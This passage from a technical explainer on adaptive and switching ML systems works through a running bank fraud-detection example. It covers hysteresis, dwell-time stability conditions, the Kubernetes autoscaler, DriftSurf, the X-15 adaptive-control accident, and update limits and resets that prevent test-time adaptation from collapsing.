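| Enter above 14.5%, leave below 11.5% | 0.27 | 0.2% | 5.4 | 19 |
| Two windows in a row across 12% | 1.5 | 1.7% | 3.3 | 10 |
| Three windows in a row across 12% | 0.14 | 0.3% | 5.9 | 2.8 |
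| One threshold, 12%, with minimum dwell time | 6.7 | 34% | 1.4 to 10.4 | 8.7 |

Requiring three windows in a row does about as well as hysteresis at the normal error rate and much better at 13%, but this advantage depends on the windows being independent. If neighbouring windows share half their payments, as they do when the bank recomputes the rate every 200 payments, the chance that both exceed 12% by luck rises from 0.8% to about 2.8%. A fraud campaign or a badly trained reviewer that affects several windows has a similar effect.

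The minimum dwell time caps the number of switches, but it also makes every false entry into cautious mode last at least 10 windows, so a bank with nothing wrong spends a third of its time in that mode. Combining the same dwell time with the two hysteresis thresholds reduces that share to 1.4%, and the bank still switches about 0.27 times per 100 windows.

Longer windows are the simplest alternative. With windows of 1,600 payments and the single 12% threshold, the bank would switch about 0.19 times in the time taken by 100 short windows, and the mean wait after a rise to 13% would be about 4.5 short windows. Both figures are lower than with two thresholds. Anyone proposing a complicated switching rule should first check whether averaging over more data works as well.

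A cooling-off period blocks particular actions for a set time after a switch. It can apply in only one direction: the bank might let the system enter cautious mode at any time but forbid it to leave within 10 windows. The bank might also block retraining and threshold changes after a switch, while still allowing staff to reverse the switch. The right length depends on how long labels take to arrive. If they take a month, the labels that arrive in the first month after a switch describe decisions made before it, so a shorter cooling-off period lets the system react twice to the same evidence.

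Both waiting rules can keep the system in a bad mode, so the bank should let an emergency signal or a staff member override them, at least for switches to the safer mode.

### A deployed example: the Kubernetes autoscaler

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on clusters of computers. Its autoscaler adjusts the number of pods, the running copies of a program, to match demand. It does not learn, but it faces the same problem of acting on a noisy measurement. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule, which the software applies every 15 seconds by default:

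$$\text{desired pods} = \left\lceil \text{current pods} \times \frac{\text{current metric}}{\text{desired metric}} \right\rceil.$$

If 50 pods run at 90% processor use and the target is 75%, the Kubernetes autoscaler raises the number of pods to 60. To avoid responding to every small fluctuation, it skips any change by default if the metric is within 10% of its target. *KEP-4951*, the proposal to make this tolerance adjustable, gives the example of 100 pods with a metric 7% above target, which the autoscaler would otherwise increase to 107.

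Kubernetes (2025) calls this tolerance "a form of hysteresis". The term fits because the number of pods then depends partly on how many were already running. If the load needs exactly 100 pods, a program with 95 stays at 95 and one with 105 stays at 105. Confusingly, the main documentation compares flapping itself to hysteresis. Older releases had one tolerance for a whole cluster, while newer ones let users set it for each program, with separate values for adding and removing pods.

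The autoscaler also has a stabilization window. Before removing pods, it uses the highest pod count it has calculated over the past five minutes, so a brief dip in demand doesn't cause it to remove any. It has no such window for adding pods, which lets it respond to a surge at once. Kubernetes also provides limits on how many pods the autoscaler may add or remove in a given period.

This asymmetry makes sense because a few idle pods cost little, while having too few pods can make a service fail. The bank could copy it by entering cautious mode quickly and leaving it slowly, but each false alarm would take up reviewers' time.

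The autoscaler also sets aside processor readings from pods that are not yet ready, because a new pod often uses a lot of processing power while it starts. Counting those readings could lead the autoscaler to add still more pods. The bank could copy this safeguard by disregarding error rates that still mix decisions from before and after a switch.

### A trial before commitment: DriftSurf

The rules so far set how strong a signal must be before the system acts on it. A trial period instead lets the system prepare the alternative and compare it with the current model before committing. *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Jothimurugesan and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that does this by switching between a stable and a reactive state. It can use a sensitive detector because an alarm only starts a trial.

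In the stable state, DriftSurf trains one model, called the predictive model, on all the data since that model was created. It also keeps frozen snapshots of this model from when it performed best in the two most recent periods of $W$ batches. The snapshots do not learn from new data, so they cannot hide a gradual drift by adapting to it.

1. When a new batch arrives, DriftSurf tests the better snapshot on it. If the snapshot's error exceeds its best recorded error by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the algorithm enters the reactive state.
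2. It starts a second model, the reactive model, from random parameters and trains it only on data from the current batch onwards. The predictive model also continues to learn.
3. For each batch, the model that did better on the previous batch makes the predictions.
4. If the snapshot's error falls back within the tolerance, the trial ends early and the old model stays. A later alarm then starts a fresh reactive model, with no data from before that alarm.
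5. Halfway through a trial of $r$ batches, DriftSurf freezes a copy of the reactive model. It uses the remaining $r/2$ batches to compare this copy with the old snapshot.
6. If the reactive copy's error is lower by more than a second tolerance $\delta'$, the reactive model replaces the predictive model. Otherwise the old model stays. In both cases the algorithm returns to the stable state.

For the bank, suppose $\delta$ is 4 points, $\delta'$ is 2 points and a trial lasts four batches. The snapshot's best recorded error is 10%, and a batch with 15% error starts a trial. The reactive model trains on two batches, and is then frozen and compared with the old snapshot on the next two. If the snapshot has a 16% error on both, the trial runs to its end, and the new model must average below 14% error to replace it.

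The final comparison is fair because neither frozen model has trained on the test batches. In an earlier version of the paper, Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues (2020) compared the two models on data that both had already learned from. They also trained an extra model in the stable state to catch drifts that began during a trial. The early exit in step 4 later replaced this extra model.

The theoretical guarantee compares DriftSurf with Aware, a hypothetical algorithm that knows when each drift occurs and starts a new model at that moment. With high probability, after a recovery period, DriftSurf's bound on excess training error is within a constant factor of Aware's. In a period without drift, DriftSurf also eventually uses at least half the data that Aware uses, whereas a system that resets at every alarm repeatedly discards its data.

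The proof needs assumptions that the bank does not meet. Drifts must be abrupt and keep harming the old model for long enough, and some model must be able to make zero errors on every distribution, which the bank's label noise alone rules out. The bounds are also loose. Without drift, the chance of entering the reactive state at a given step is at most $2e^{-m\delta^2/8}$, where $m$ is the batch size and $\delta$ is the tolerance. For batches of 400 and a tolerance of 4.5 points, the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% with a tolerance of 5 points would take batches of about 17,000.

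The evidence for practical use therefore comes from the tests. Tahmasbi and colleagues used ten datasets, five synthetic, two real with artificial drift and three real. Variants of some datasets brought the number of comparisons to 13. Using logistic regression models, they compared DriftSurf with MDDM, a drift detector; AUE, an ensemble of ten models; and a plain detector that used DriftSurf's alarm but reset the model every time.

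DriftSurf had the lowest average error, or tied for it, in eight of the 13 comparisons. On electricity prices, its error was 29.0%, compared with 32.0% for the plain detector and 34.4% for MDDM, which kept signalling drift. DriftSurf also had a lower error than Aware in seven of the 13 comparisons. Aware restarts at the exact moment of a drift, so this is further evidence that doing so is not always the best response.

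The trial's advantage comes partly from extra computation, because DriftSurf trains two models during each one. When Tahmasbi and colleagues gave every method the same total number of training steps, DriftSurf beat the ensemble in all 13 comparisons, but against the plain detector it had six wins, six losses and a tie.

Step 3 also allows switching during the trial, since the model in use can change after every batch. A version that kept the old model until the trial ended had an average error of 22.9% instead of 22.1%. That version may still be the better choice if each change of model is disruptive, as it would be for the bank's reviewers.

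DriftSurf is now mainly of historical interest. Its closest forerunner was Bach and Maloof's pair of stable and reactive models, which in effect ran a trial continuously. The two methods DriftSurf was tested against date from 2018 and 2013. Lu and colleagues' later three-way trial also adjusts the alarm threshold, and later results from Vaquet and Hinder cast doubt on whether an alarm is needed at all when drift is mild.

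### Why switching between two stable modes can be unstable

Noise is not the only reason to limit switching. Two modes can each be stable, meaning that deviations die out if the system stays in that mode, and still form an unstable system when it alternates between them. Take a system with two deviations from normal, $a$ and $b$, and two modes that act on them through these matrices:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

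Mode 1 turns the deviations $(a,b)$ into $(2b,0)$, and mode 2 turns them into $(0,2a)$. Two steps in either mode bring both deviations to zero. But if the system starts at $(1,0)$ and alternates between modes, beginning with mode 2, the state becomes $(0,2)$, $(4,0)$, $(0,8)$, then $(16,0)$, so the nonzero deviation doubles at every step. Each mode doubles a deviation and moves it to the other component, and the system switches modes just before the next step would remove it.

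Something similar could happen at the bank. Cautious mode might reduce missed fraud but add to the backlog of reviews, while standard mode might clear the backlog by letting more fraud through. The system could settle in either mode if the bank kept it there for long enough.

In the example, staying in each mode for two steps is enough. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, prove a general condition for systems that move in discrete steps. Leaving outside disturbances aside, suppose that in every mode the size of the deviation after $t$ steps is at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times its starting size. Here $\kappa \ge 1$ allows for temporary growth, and $\rho < 1$ is the factor by which the bound shrinks at each step. The state stays bounded if the system remains in each mode for at least $\tau$ steps, where

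$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For the two matrices, $\kappa = 8$ and $\rho = 1/4$ satisfy the assumption. The right-hand side is then 1.5, so two steps suffice.

Nakamura and colleagues also ran simulations with four controllers that each stabilised the same small system. In 300 trials, they varied the costs to encourage rapid switching between two of the controllers. Deviations and costs were much larger without a minimum dwell time than with a minimum of seven steps. In a separate experiment, with costs that were less likely to cause rapid switching, removing the minimum dwell time made little difference. A system that needs a dwell time can therefore run without one for a long time before the problem becomes apparent.

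A fixed minimum is stricter than necessary. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed in 1999 that a system can sometimes switch quickly as long as it switches slowly on average. Their condition is that, for all times $s \le t$,

$$N_\sigma(s,t) \le N_0 + \frac{t-s}{\tau_D}.$$

The switching signal $\sigma$ gives the active mode at each moment, and $N_\sigma(s,t)$ is the number of switches between times $s$ and $t$. The average dwell time is $\tau_D$, and the chatter bound $N_0$ allows for bursts of switches. With $N_0 = 3$ and $\tau_D = 10$ windows, the bank could switch at most 13 times in any 100 windows, but three of those switches could come almost at once.

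Hespanha and Morse prove that if every mode is linear and stable with a common margin, some value of $\tau_D$ is large enough to make the whole system stable, whatever the chatter bound. The reason is a balance between growth and decay. Give each mode its own measure $V$ of the distance from the normal state, chosen so that it shrinks at a rate of at least $2\lambda_0$ while that mode is active. A switch replaces one measure with another, which may be up to $\mu$ times as large. Over a period of length $T$, the distance therefore changes by a factor of at most

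$$\mu^{N_0}\exp\!\left[\left(\frac{\ln\mu}{\tau_D}-2\lambda_0\right)T\right].$$

This factor goes to zero if $\tau_D > \ln\mu/(2\lambda_0)$. Bursts affect only the constant in front. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) describes the same idea in terms of energy. A switch adds energy, and the stable modes then need time to dissipate it.

Hysteresis can produce this slow average switching. Hespanha and Morse consider a supervisor that scores each of $m$ controllers by its past squared errors, discounting old errors at a rate set by $\lambda$. It switches only if the current controller's score is at least $1+h$ times the lowest score. The average dwell time is then $\log(1+h)/(2\lambda m)$. With two controllers and $\lambda = 0.01$ per window, a margin $h$ of 10% gives an average of 2.4 windows, and a margin of 50% gives about 10. Unlike a fixed dwell time, hysteresis lets the supervisor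 leave a bad controller early, which matters in a nonlinear system because a forced wait can let deviations grow without limit.

A dwell-time bound that is safe as a fixed minimum may not be safe as an average, so designers cannot simply reuse the same number. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

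For a learned model, $\lambda_0$ and $\mu$ are hard to find at all. The bank would have to know that deviations die out in each mode, how fast, and how much a switch can make things worse. The relevant state includes the model's parameters, the queue of unreviewed payments and the behaviour of thieves, and the bank has no equation that describes these together. Retraining also changes the modes themselves, so constants measured last month may no longer apply. Past data can give rough estimates, but only for conditions under which the system has already operated. The bank can still adopt a dwell time as a sensible precaution, but it can't present the theorem as proof that its system is stable.

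### Hysteresis and dwell time in agent systems

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents, systems that choose their own actions, tools or methods while they run. The supporting evidence is mostly proofs about simplified models.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, extend the average dwell-time condition to an agent that adapts its parameters while it switches between controllers. In the notation above, their requirement becomes

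$$\tau_D > \frac{\ln\mu}{2\lambda_0 - Lv},$$

where $v$ is the maximum adaptation rate and $L$ is the sensitivity of the distance measure to changes in the parameters. Faster adaptation uses up part of the stability margin and so requires slower switching. In their example, $2\lambda_0 = 0.609$, $\mu = 2.2$ and $L = 0.8$. The required average dwell time is 1.30 seconds without adaptation, 1.6 seconds at $v = 0.15$ and 3.8 seconds at $v = 0.5$. Above about $v = 0.76$, no dwell time meets the condition. Delays in the agent's decisions reduce the margin in the same way.

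They also prove that hysteresis can guarantee a minimum dwell time. If an agent switches when a score passes $+h$ or $-h$, and the score can change by at most $M$ per second, each mode lasts at least $2h/M$ seconds. This guarantee holds only if the score can't jump. The bank's measured error rate can move by several points from one window to the next, so its hysteresis makes rapid switching rare but still possible.

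Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, study an agent that decides whether to keep a specialised sub-agent or return to general-purpose execution. They prove that with one threshold and a true value exactly on it, even tiny estimation errors can flip the decision at every step. With two thresholds separated by a gap $g$, and estimation errors never larger than $\eta$, the number of switches is at most

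$$1 + \frac{\text{total movement of the true value}}{g - 2\eta},$$

provided that $g$ exceeds $2\eta$. The bank's gap of 3 points would satisfy this only if the measured rate never strayed more than 1.5 points from the truth. That is one standard deviation for a window of 400 payments, and about a third of windows miss by more. To keep three standard deviations within 1.5 points, the bank would need windows of more than 3,600 payments. The earlier calculation shows that hysteresis helps well before this guarantee applies.

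Two other papers extend the theory to related problems. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a minimum dwell time for linear systems whose behaviour the controller must learn as it runs, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems with Memory* (2026) combines two thresholds with a minimum dwell time in a rule for damping surges in networks. The system may relax only when both warning indicators have fallen below their lower thresholds, and the dwell time limits how many periods of intervention can occur.

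The experimental evidence is thinner. Eslami and Yu tested their condition on a simulated system with two variables and two stable modes. The system became unstable when switching was too fast, and longer delays required slower switching, as the theory predicts. But they give the shortest stable dwell time without delay as about 1.2 seconds in the text and about 1.35 seconds in a figure caption. If 1.35 seconds is right, the system was unstable at some dwell times that should have been stable by their calculation, probably because of the constants they estimated from the two modes' matrices. They acknowledge that such constants may be hard to establish for large language models, and none of their simulations includes a language model.

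*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses Hespanha and Morse's formula to calculate an average dwell time of about 12 seconds for an agent system with eight regimes and a hysteresis margin of 10%, but acknowledges that the formula's assumptions have not been shown to hold for an agent.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave language-model agents a numerical emotional state with adjustable inertia and measured the area between the state's path down and its path back up. The area was zero for agents without memory, 6.85 with moderate inertia and 21.19 with high inertia. Hysteresis here means dependence on the past, and the experiment did not test whether it prevents harmful switching. It does show another drawback of steadiness: an agent with high inertia can respond differently to the same input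 depending on what came before, which also makes its behaviour harder to audit.

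## Limiting how fast and how far the model changes

Unlike a system that switches between two modes that people could test in advance, a system that updates its own parameters can end up in a state that nobody has tested. It may get there through many small steps that each look harmless. Designers therefore limit how fast and how far the model may change, though these limits also slow down or block changes that the model needs.

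### Noise and lag

The simplest self-adjusting estimate is an exponentially weighted average. At each step it moves a fraction $a$ of the way from its current value towards the new measurement $x_t$:

$$m_t = (1-a)\,m_{t-1} + a\,x_t.$$

Suppose the noise in each measurement is independent and has variance $s^2$, while the true value rises by $c$ at every step.

Measurement noise makes the estimate fluctuate. Each measurement enters with weight $a$, and every later step multiplies that weight by $1-a$. The variances of the weighted noise terms add up to $a^2s^2(1+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^4+\dots)$, which equals $as^2/(2-a)$.

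Drift makes the estimate lag. Once the estimate rises as fast as the true value, it stays a constant distance $\ell$ behind. Before each update the gap widens to $\ell+c$, and the update leaves a fraction $1-a$ of it. So $\ell=(1-a)(\ell+c)$, which gives $\ell=(1-a)c/a$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\frac{a s^2}{2-a}+\left(\frac{(1-a)\,c}{a}\right)^2.$$

With $s=1$ and $c=0.001$, three choices of $a$ give the following errors.

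| $a$ | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.0001 | 0.053 |
| 0.016 | 0.0081 | 0.0038 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.9980 | 1.0 |

The best value of $a$ is about 0.016. For small $a$ it is roughly $(2c/s)^{2/3}$, so when drift is eight times as fast, the best $a$ is only four times as large. Under steady drift, adapting too slowly is worse than adapting too quickly. If $a$ is six times too large, the error is about 4 times its minimum, and if $a$ is six times too small, the error is about 12 times its minimum.

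A sliding window has the same trade-off between noise and lag. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the effective sample size of exponential weighting, which in this notation is $(2-a)/a$. For $a=0.016$ that is 124 measurements. A plain average of the last 124 measurements has the same noise and, under steady drift, exactly the same lag. Unlike exponential weighting, a window needs storage for its contents, and its average can jump when an old burst of errors drops out.

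Late labels add to the lag. If each measurement arrives $d$ steps late, the true value has moved a further $dc$. In the example, a delay of 30 steps raises the smallest possible error from 0.012 to about 0.016 and the best $a$ slightly, to 0.018. This calculation leaves out the oscillation that delayed corrections can cause when the system also acts on the estimate.

The bank can measure $s$ from past data, but it rarely knows $c$, which can change without notice, so formulas for the best rate are a starting point for tests. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) found that half the theoretical learning rate worked better than the full rate for updating the weights of several combined models under distribution shift.

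### Limits per update, per day and in total

A cap on the size of each update limits the effect of one bad batch. It doesn't limit the speed of change, because the system may update more often than the designer expected. If the bank allows the fraud threshold to move by up to 0.002 per update and the system updates every hour, the threshold can move by 0.048 in a day.

A cap on change per unit of time fixes this, but it still lets the model move any distance if it keeps going in one direction. Only a limit on the total distance from the validated model prevents that. A total limit alone would let the model jump to the edge of its range in a single step, so most systems need limits on both speed and distance.

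Suppose the bank lets the threshold move by at most 0.002 a day and keeps it within 0.05 of its validated value. A faulty error signal would take at least 25 days to push the threshold to the edge of that range, which gives staff time to notice. But a justified change of 0.03 would also take at least 15 days. If the misplaced threshold initially adds 3 percentage points to the error rate, and this excess falls steadily to zero over the 15 days, the delay causes about 700 extra errors at 3,000 payments a day.

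The limits also have to account for the label delay. If labels take a month to arrive, the threshold can reach the edge before the bank has received one label for a payment scored under a changed threshold. With a cap of 0.001 a day, the threshold would be little more than halfway to the edge when the first such label arrived, but the justified change would take 30 days.

### Clipping, projection, penalties and dead zones

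Clipping enforces a cap on speed. If a proposed change $\Delta$ is longer than the allowed length $u$, the system scales it down:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{u}{\|\Delta\|}\right).$$

Scaling down the whole update keeps its direction, whereas clipping each parameter separately can change it. To enforce a daily cap, the system also has to record how far the model has already moved that day. It should discard any part of an update that exceeds the limit, because if it saves that part for later, the model can keep moving after the reason for the change has gone.

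Projection limits how far the model can change. After each update, the system replaces any parameters outside the allowed set with the nearest ones inside it. The bank's threshold, for example, just stops at the edge of its range.

Distance between parameters is a poor guide to behaviour, though. Moving the threshold by 0.002 may affect five payments a day or a hundred, depending on how many scores lie near it. In a neural network, a small change to one layer can alter many predictions. A penalty on changes in the outputs addresses this directly. The system minimises

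$$\text{loss on new data}+\lambda\cdot\text{average of }\bigl(f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the updated model, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the validated one and the average covers a fixed set of reference payments.

A penalty discourages change without capping it, so strong evidence can still move the model a long way. It also holds back correct changes. If the new data support moving a setting by 0.03 and the penalty pulls equally hard towards the old value, the setting moves only 0.015 and stays there. Some systems instead penalise distance from the previous model. This avoids a permanent pull towards the old value, but small changes can add up without limit.

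A dead zone is a range of small errors that the system ignores. For the bank's windows of 400 payments, a dead zone of 3 percentage points, or two standard deviations, on either side of 10% would ignore about 95% of random deviations. It would also ignore a true rise to 12% in roughly three windows out of four. The Kubernetes autoscaler's 10% tolerance is a dead zone.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, an American research rocket plane, broke up after falling from a peak altitude of about 266,000 feet, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew. That system, the MH-96, adjusted its own parameters in flight, though it was not a learned model.

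The MH-96, the adaptive flight control system on one of the three X-15 aircraft, adjusted its own gains, which set how far the control surfaces moved to correct a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. A small movement of the surfaces turns the aircraft quickly in dense air, but even a large one does almost nothing near the edge of space. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This kept the gain near its critical value, the highest at which the loop is stable. The method needed no accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics, and NASA considered this X-15 superior to the two with fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere.

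The method relied on oscillation to show that the gain was too high, but oscillation was often an unreliable sign. Slack in the control linkage, which NASA calls hysteresis, hid small oscillations, so the gain drifted above the critical value. Electrical noise and abrupt pilot commands pushed the gain too low. Very large commands could saturate the electronics, which masked the oscillation and let the gain rise too far. NASA reports that this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

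The gains had upper and lower limits, and before the first flight the engineers had lowered the whole range to stop the tail surfaces from vibrating. But the maximum suited thin air, and at lower altitudes it was far above the critical value. A fixed range can't guarantee safety if the safe values change with the conditions.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline of the last flight. One minute after launch, electrical arcing in an experiment disturbed the aircraft's power supply for nearly three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading. About four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, in an upside-down dive. Within seven seconds the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed.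 The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The adaptive system failed in the final dive and contributed to the loss of the aircraft, but accounts differ on what caused the break-up. NASA's 1971 report attributes it to the aircraft's own violent motions, which continued because the saturated system no longer damped them. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to the loads from the oscillating control surfaces.

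The system's part in causing the spin is less clear. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one did. This shows that such a failure could have caused the accident, but not that it did, because the researchers chose the size of the failure and worked from radio transcripts without recorded flight data. Their simulation also didn't reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings before the spin or the pilot's recovery from it.

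The later NASA studies place more weight on other failures. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found from reconstructed flight data that electrical, control and instrument faults had also affected the pilot's decisions. In the account by Barshi and colleagues, the experiment had not passed its required environmental tests, ground control kept telling Adams that the flight looked good, and Adams probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. They also found that Adams had forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control of the thrusters. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. A self-adjusting system therefore needs a way to stop adapting that does not depend on an overloaded person remembering to use it.

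### Parameter drift and its remedies

Control engineers call a more general form of this instability parameter drift. An adaptive rule that changes a parameter whenever there is an error will never stop changing it if noise keeps the error from reaching zero.

Suppose the bank's system corrects a fraction $r$ of each measured deviation from the right threshold, and also adapts $r$ itself:

$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\gamma e_t^2,$$

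where $e_t$ is the measured deviation. The idea is that $r$ grows until the deviations disappear and then stays put. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, however, $e_t^2$ averages at least 1 even when the threshold is correct. With $\gamma=0.01$, $r$ rises by at least 0.01 a day on average. If labels arrive one day late, the corrections start to produce growing swings once $r$ exceeds 1. Starting from zero, $r$ gets there within about 100 days, and performance may look good for most of that time.

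A dead zone of 3 points would slow the part of this drift that comes from normally distributed noise by about 97%. It would stop the drift only if the noise never exceeded 3 points. Leakage, another standard remedy, pulls the parameter back a little at every step:

$$r_{t+1}=(1-\sigma)\,r_t+\gamma e_t^2.$$

With $\sigma=0.05$ and only noise in the measurements, $r$ settles near 0.2. But leakage also erodes a correct value in quiet periods, so the controller may respond too weakly to the next disturbance. Projection could hold $r$ below a limit such as 0.5, but the designer has to know that the limit is safe.

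Varied data also help limit how far the model changes. If a month of payments contains no foreign purchases, the data don't constrain the parameters that matter only for foreign purchases. Noise can then move those parameters a long way, and the errors won't appear until customers travel again.

Dydek and colleagues built a replacement for the MH-96 that combines several of these ideas. Its update rule has one term that reduces the error and another that pulls the parameters back, as leakage does, but only when they exceed a set bound.

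The controller also calculates how much of the error results from control surfaces that have reached their limits, and it adapts only to the rest. The bank could use the same correction. If its reviewers can check 200 payments a day, lowering the threshold to flag 400 will not catch all the extra fraud. A system that responds to the missed fraud by lowering the threshold further will keep lowering it without any benefit.

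In the simulation, the new controller completed the flight despite the 80% failure. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. They designed the controller for exactly this type of failure and tuned it at ten points along the planned flight path. It also used more measurements than the MH-96, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of bounding the parameters. Their stability proof relies on *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, which guarantees bounded behaviour only if the commands vary slowly enough.

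### How test-time adaptation collapses

Test-time adaptation lacks even a noisy measurement of the true error, so many methods instead minimise entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. A model that gives every input the same class with full confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value.

In a two-class example, let $z$ be a payment's score, with positive values indicating fraud, and let $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the predicted probability of fraud. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, so reducing entropy pushes each score further towards the class it already indicates.

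Suppose a batch has six payments at $z=-1$ and four at $z=+1$, and the update can only add the same shift to all ten scores. The six negative scores outweigh the four positive ones, so the shift is downward. When the shift reaches −0.5, the scores are −1.5 and +0.5, and the downward pull has more than doubled. Once the shift passes −1, the model classes all ten payments as legitimate, and further updates only make it more confident. Real networks adjust many parameters and don't always collapse, but a bank where most payments look legitimate would start with a much more lopsided batch.

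Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how common collapse is, defining it as accuracy below that of the same model without adaptation. Their benchmark has three levels of difficulty. In each run, an image classifier processes 7.5 million pictures while distortions such as blur and noise slowly replace one another. The table gives the accuracy of six approaches in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
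|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimating input averages only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent (minimises entropy) | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive inputs) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty on parameter change) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On an older benchmark a tenth as long, ETA reached 43.8%, against 18.0% without adaptation, and showed no sign of collapse. A method can therefore pass a short test and later fail completely. The mildest method, re-estimating the input averages, never collapsed.

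EATA's penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, and here it prevented collapse. But with a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium level, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty did not help. A cap on the size of the parameters might not have helped either, because in Press and colleagues' experiment without resets, the parameters grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed.

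### Periodic and selective resets

RDumb returns all adapted parameters to their original values every 1,000 steps, with 64 images per step. It works because its adaptation method, ETA, gains accuracy quickly and loses it slowly. On the distortions Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps. Accuracy on those distortions was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so resetting too often lowered accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late.

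Press and colleagues intended RDumb as a simple baseline, and newer methods have outperformed it. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. Its method performs about as well as RDumb without requiring users to choose an interval.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, let the model's predictions determine the timing and extent of each reset. For each batch, their method averages the model's raw scores for each class and converts the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$. It then computes the concentration

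$$C_t=\sum_c \hat p_c\log \hat p_c,$$

which is lowest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes and rises to zero when they all fall on one class.

1. The method compares $C_t$ with a running average of its earlier values. If $C_t$ is higher, it resets part of the model at once.
2. The share of layers it resets grows with the difference between the two values. It starts with the layers nearest the output, because damage from wrong labels tends to begin there. With 15 layers and a share of one half, it resets the last eight.
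3. After the reset, a penalty pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier data towards their averages from before.
4. If the adapted and original models often disagree, the method strengthens this penalty and updates the running average more slowly.

Lim and colleagues added this procedure to ROID, an existing method that blends the adapted model with the original. On the hard level of the same benchmark, accuracy rose to 22.21%, compared with 15.41% with RDumb's periodic resets and 12.48% without resets. A separate test on part of the benchmark showed that both design choices helped. The full method reached 21.36%, compared with 17.16% when the reset timing was fixed and 15.99% when every layer was reset.

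The advantage of selective resets depends on the model and the base method. With a vision transformer, selective resets beat periodic ones by only 2.4 points on the hard level. When Lim and colleagues used EATA as the base method, ReservoirTTA, a competing method from 2025, was more accurate than selective resets on the easy and medium levels. Selective resets also raised ROID's computing time per batch from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds.

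A false alarm does less harm here than it would if it triggered a full reset. In one experiment, Lim and colleagues deliberately made the method reset more often than necessary, and accuracy improved. However, a slow enough collapse can raise the running average along with $C_t$, a general danger of self-adjusting alarm thresholds.

### What a reset destroys

A reset removes accumulated errors along with everything useful the model has learned since it started. Lim and colleagues measured this for RDumb on the hard level by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by 4.32 points on average, and the other 40% lowered it by 11.55 points. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points at first, and was worthwhile only because it prevented a later collapse. Their selective resets lowered accuracy almost as often, in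 38% of cases, but by only 2.50 points.

After a harmful full reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to return to its earlier best accuracy, compared with 32 after a selective one. Lim and colleagues calculate that recovery takes up about 20% of RDumb's running time. That figure holds if every reset does harm, but if only 40% do, it is closer to 9%.

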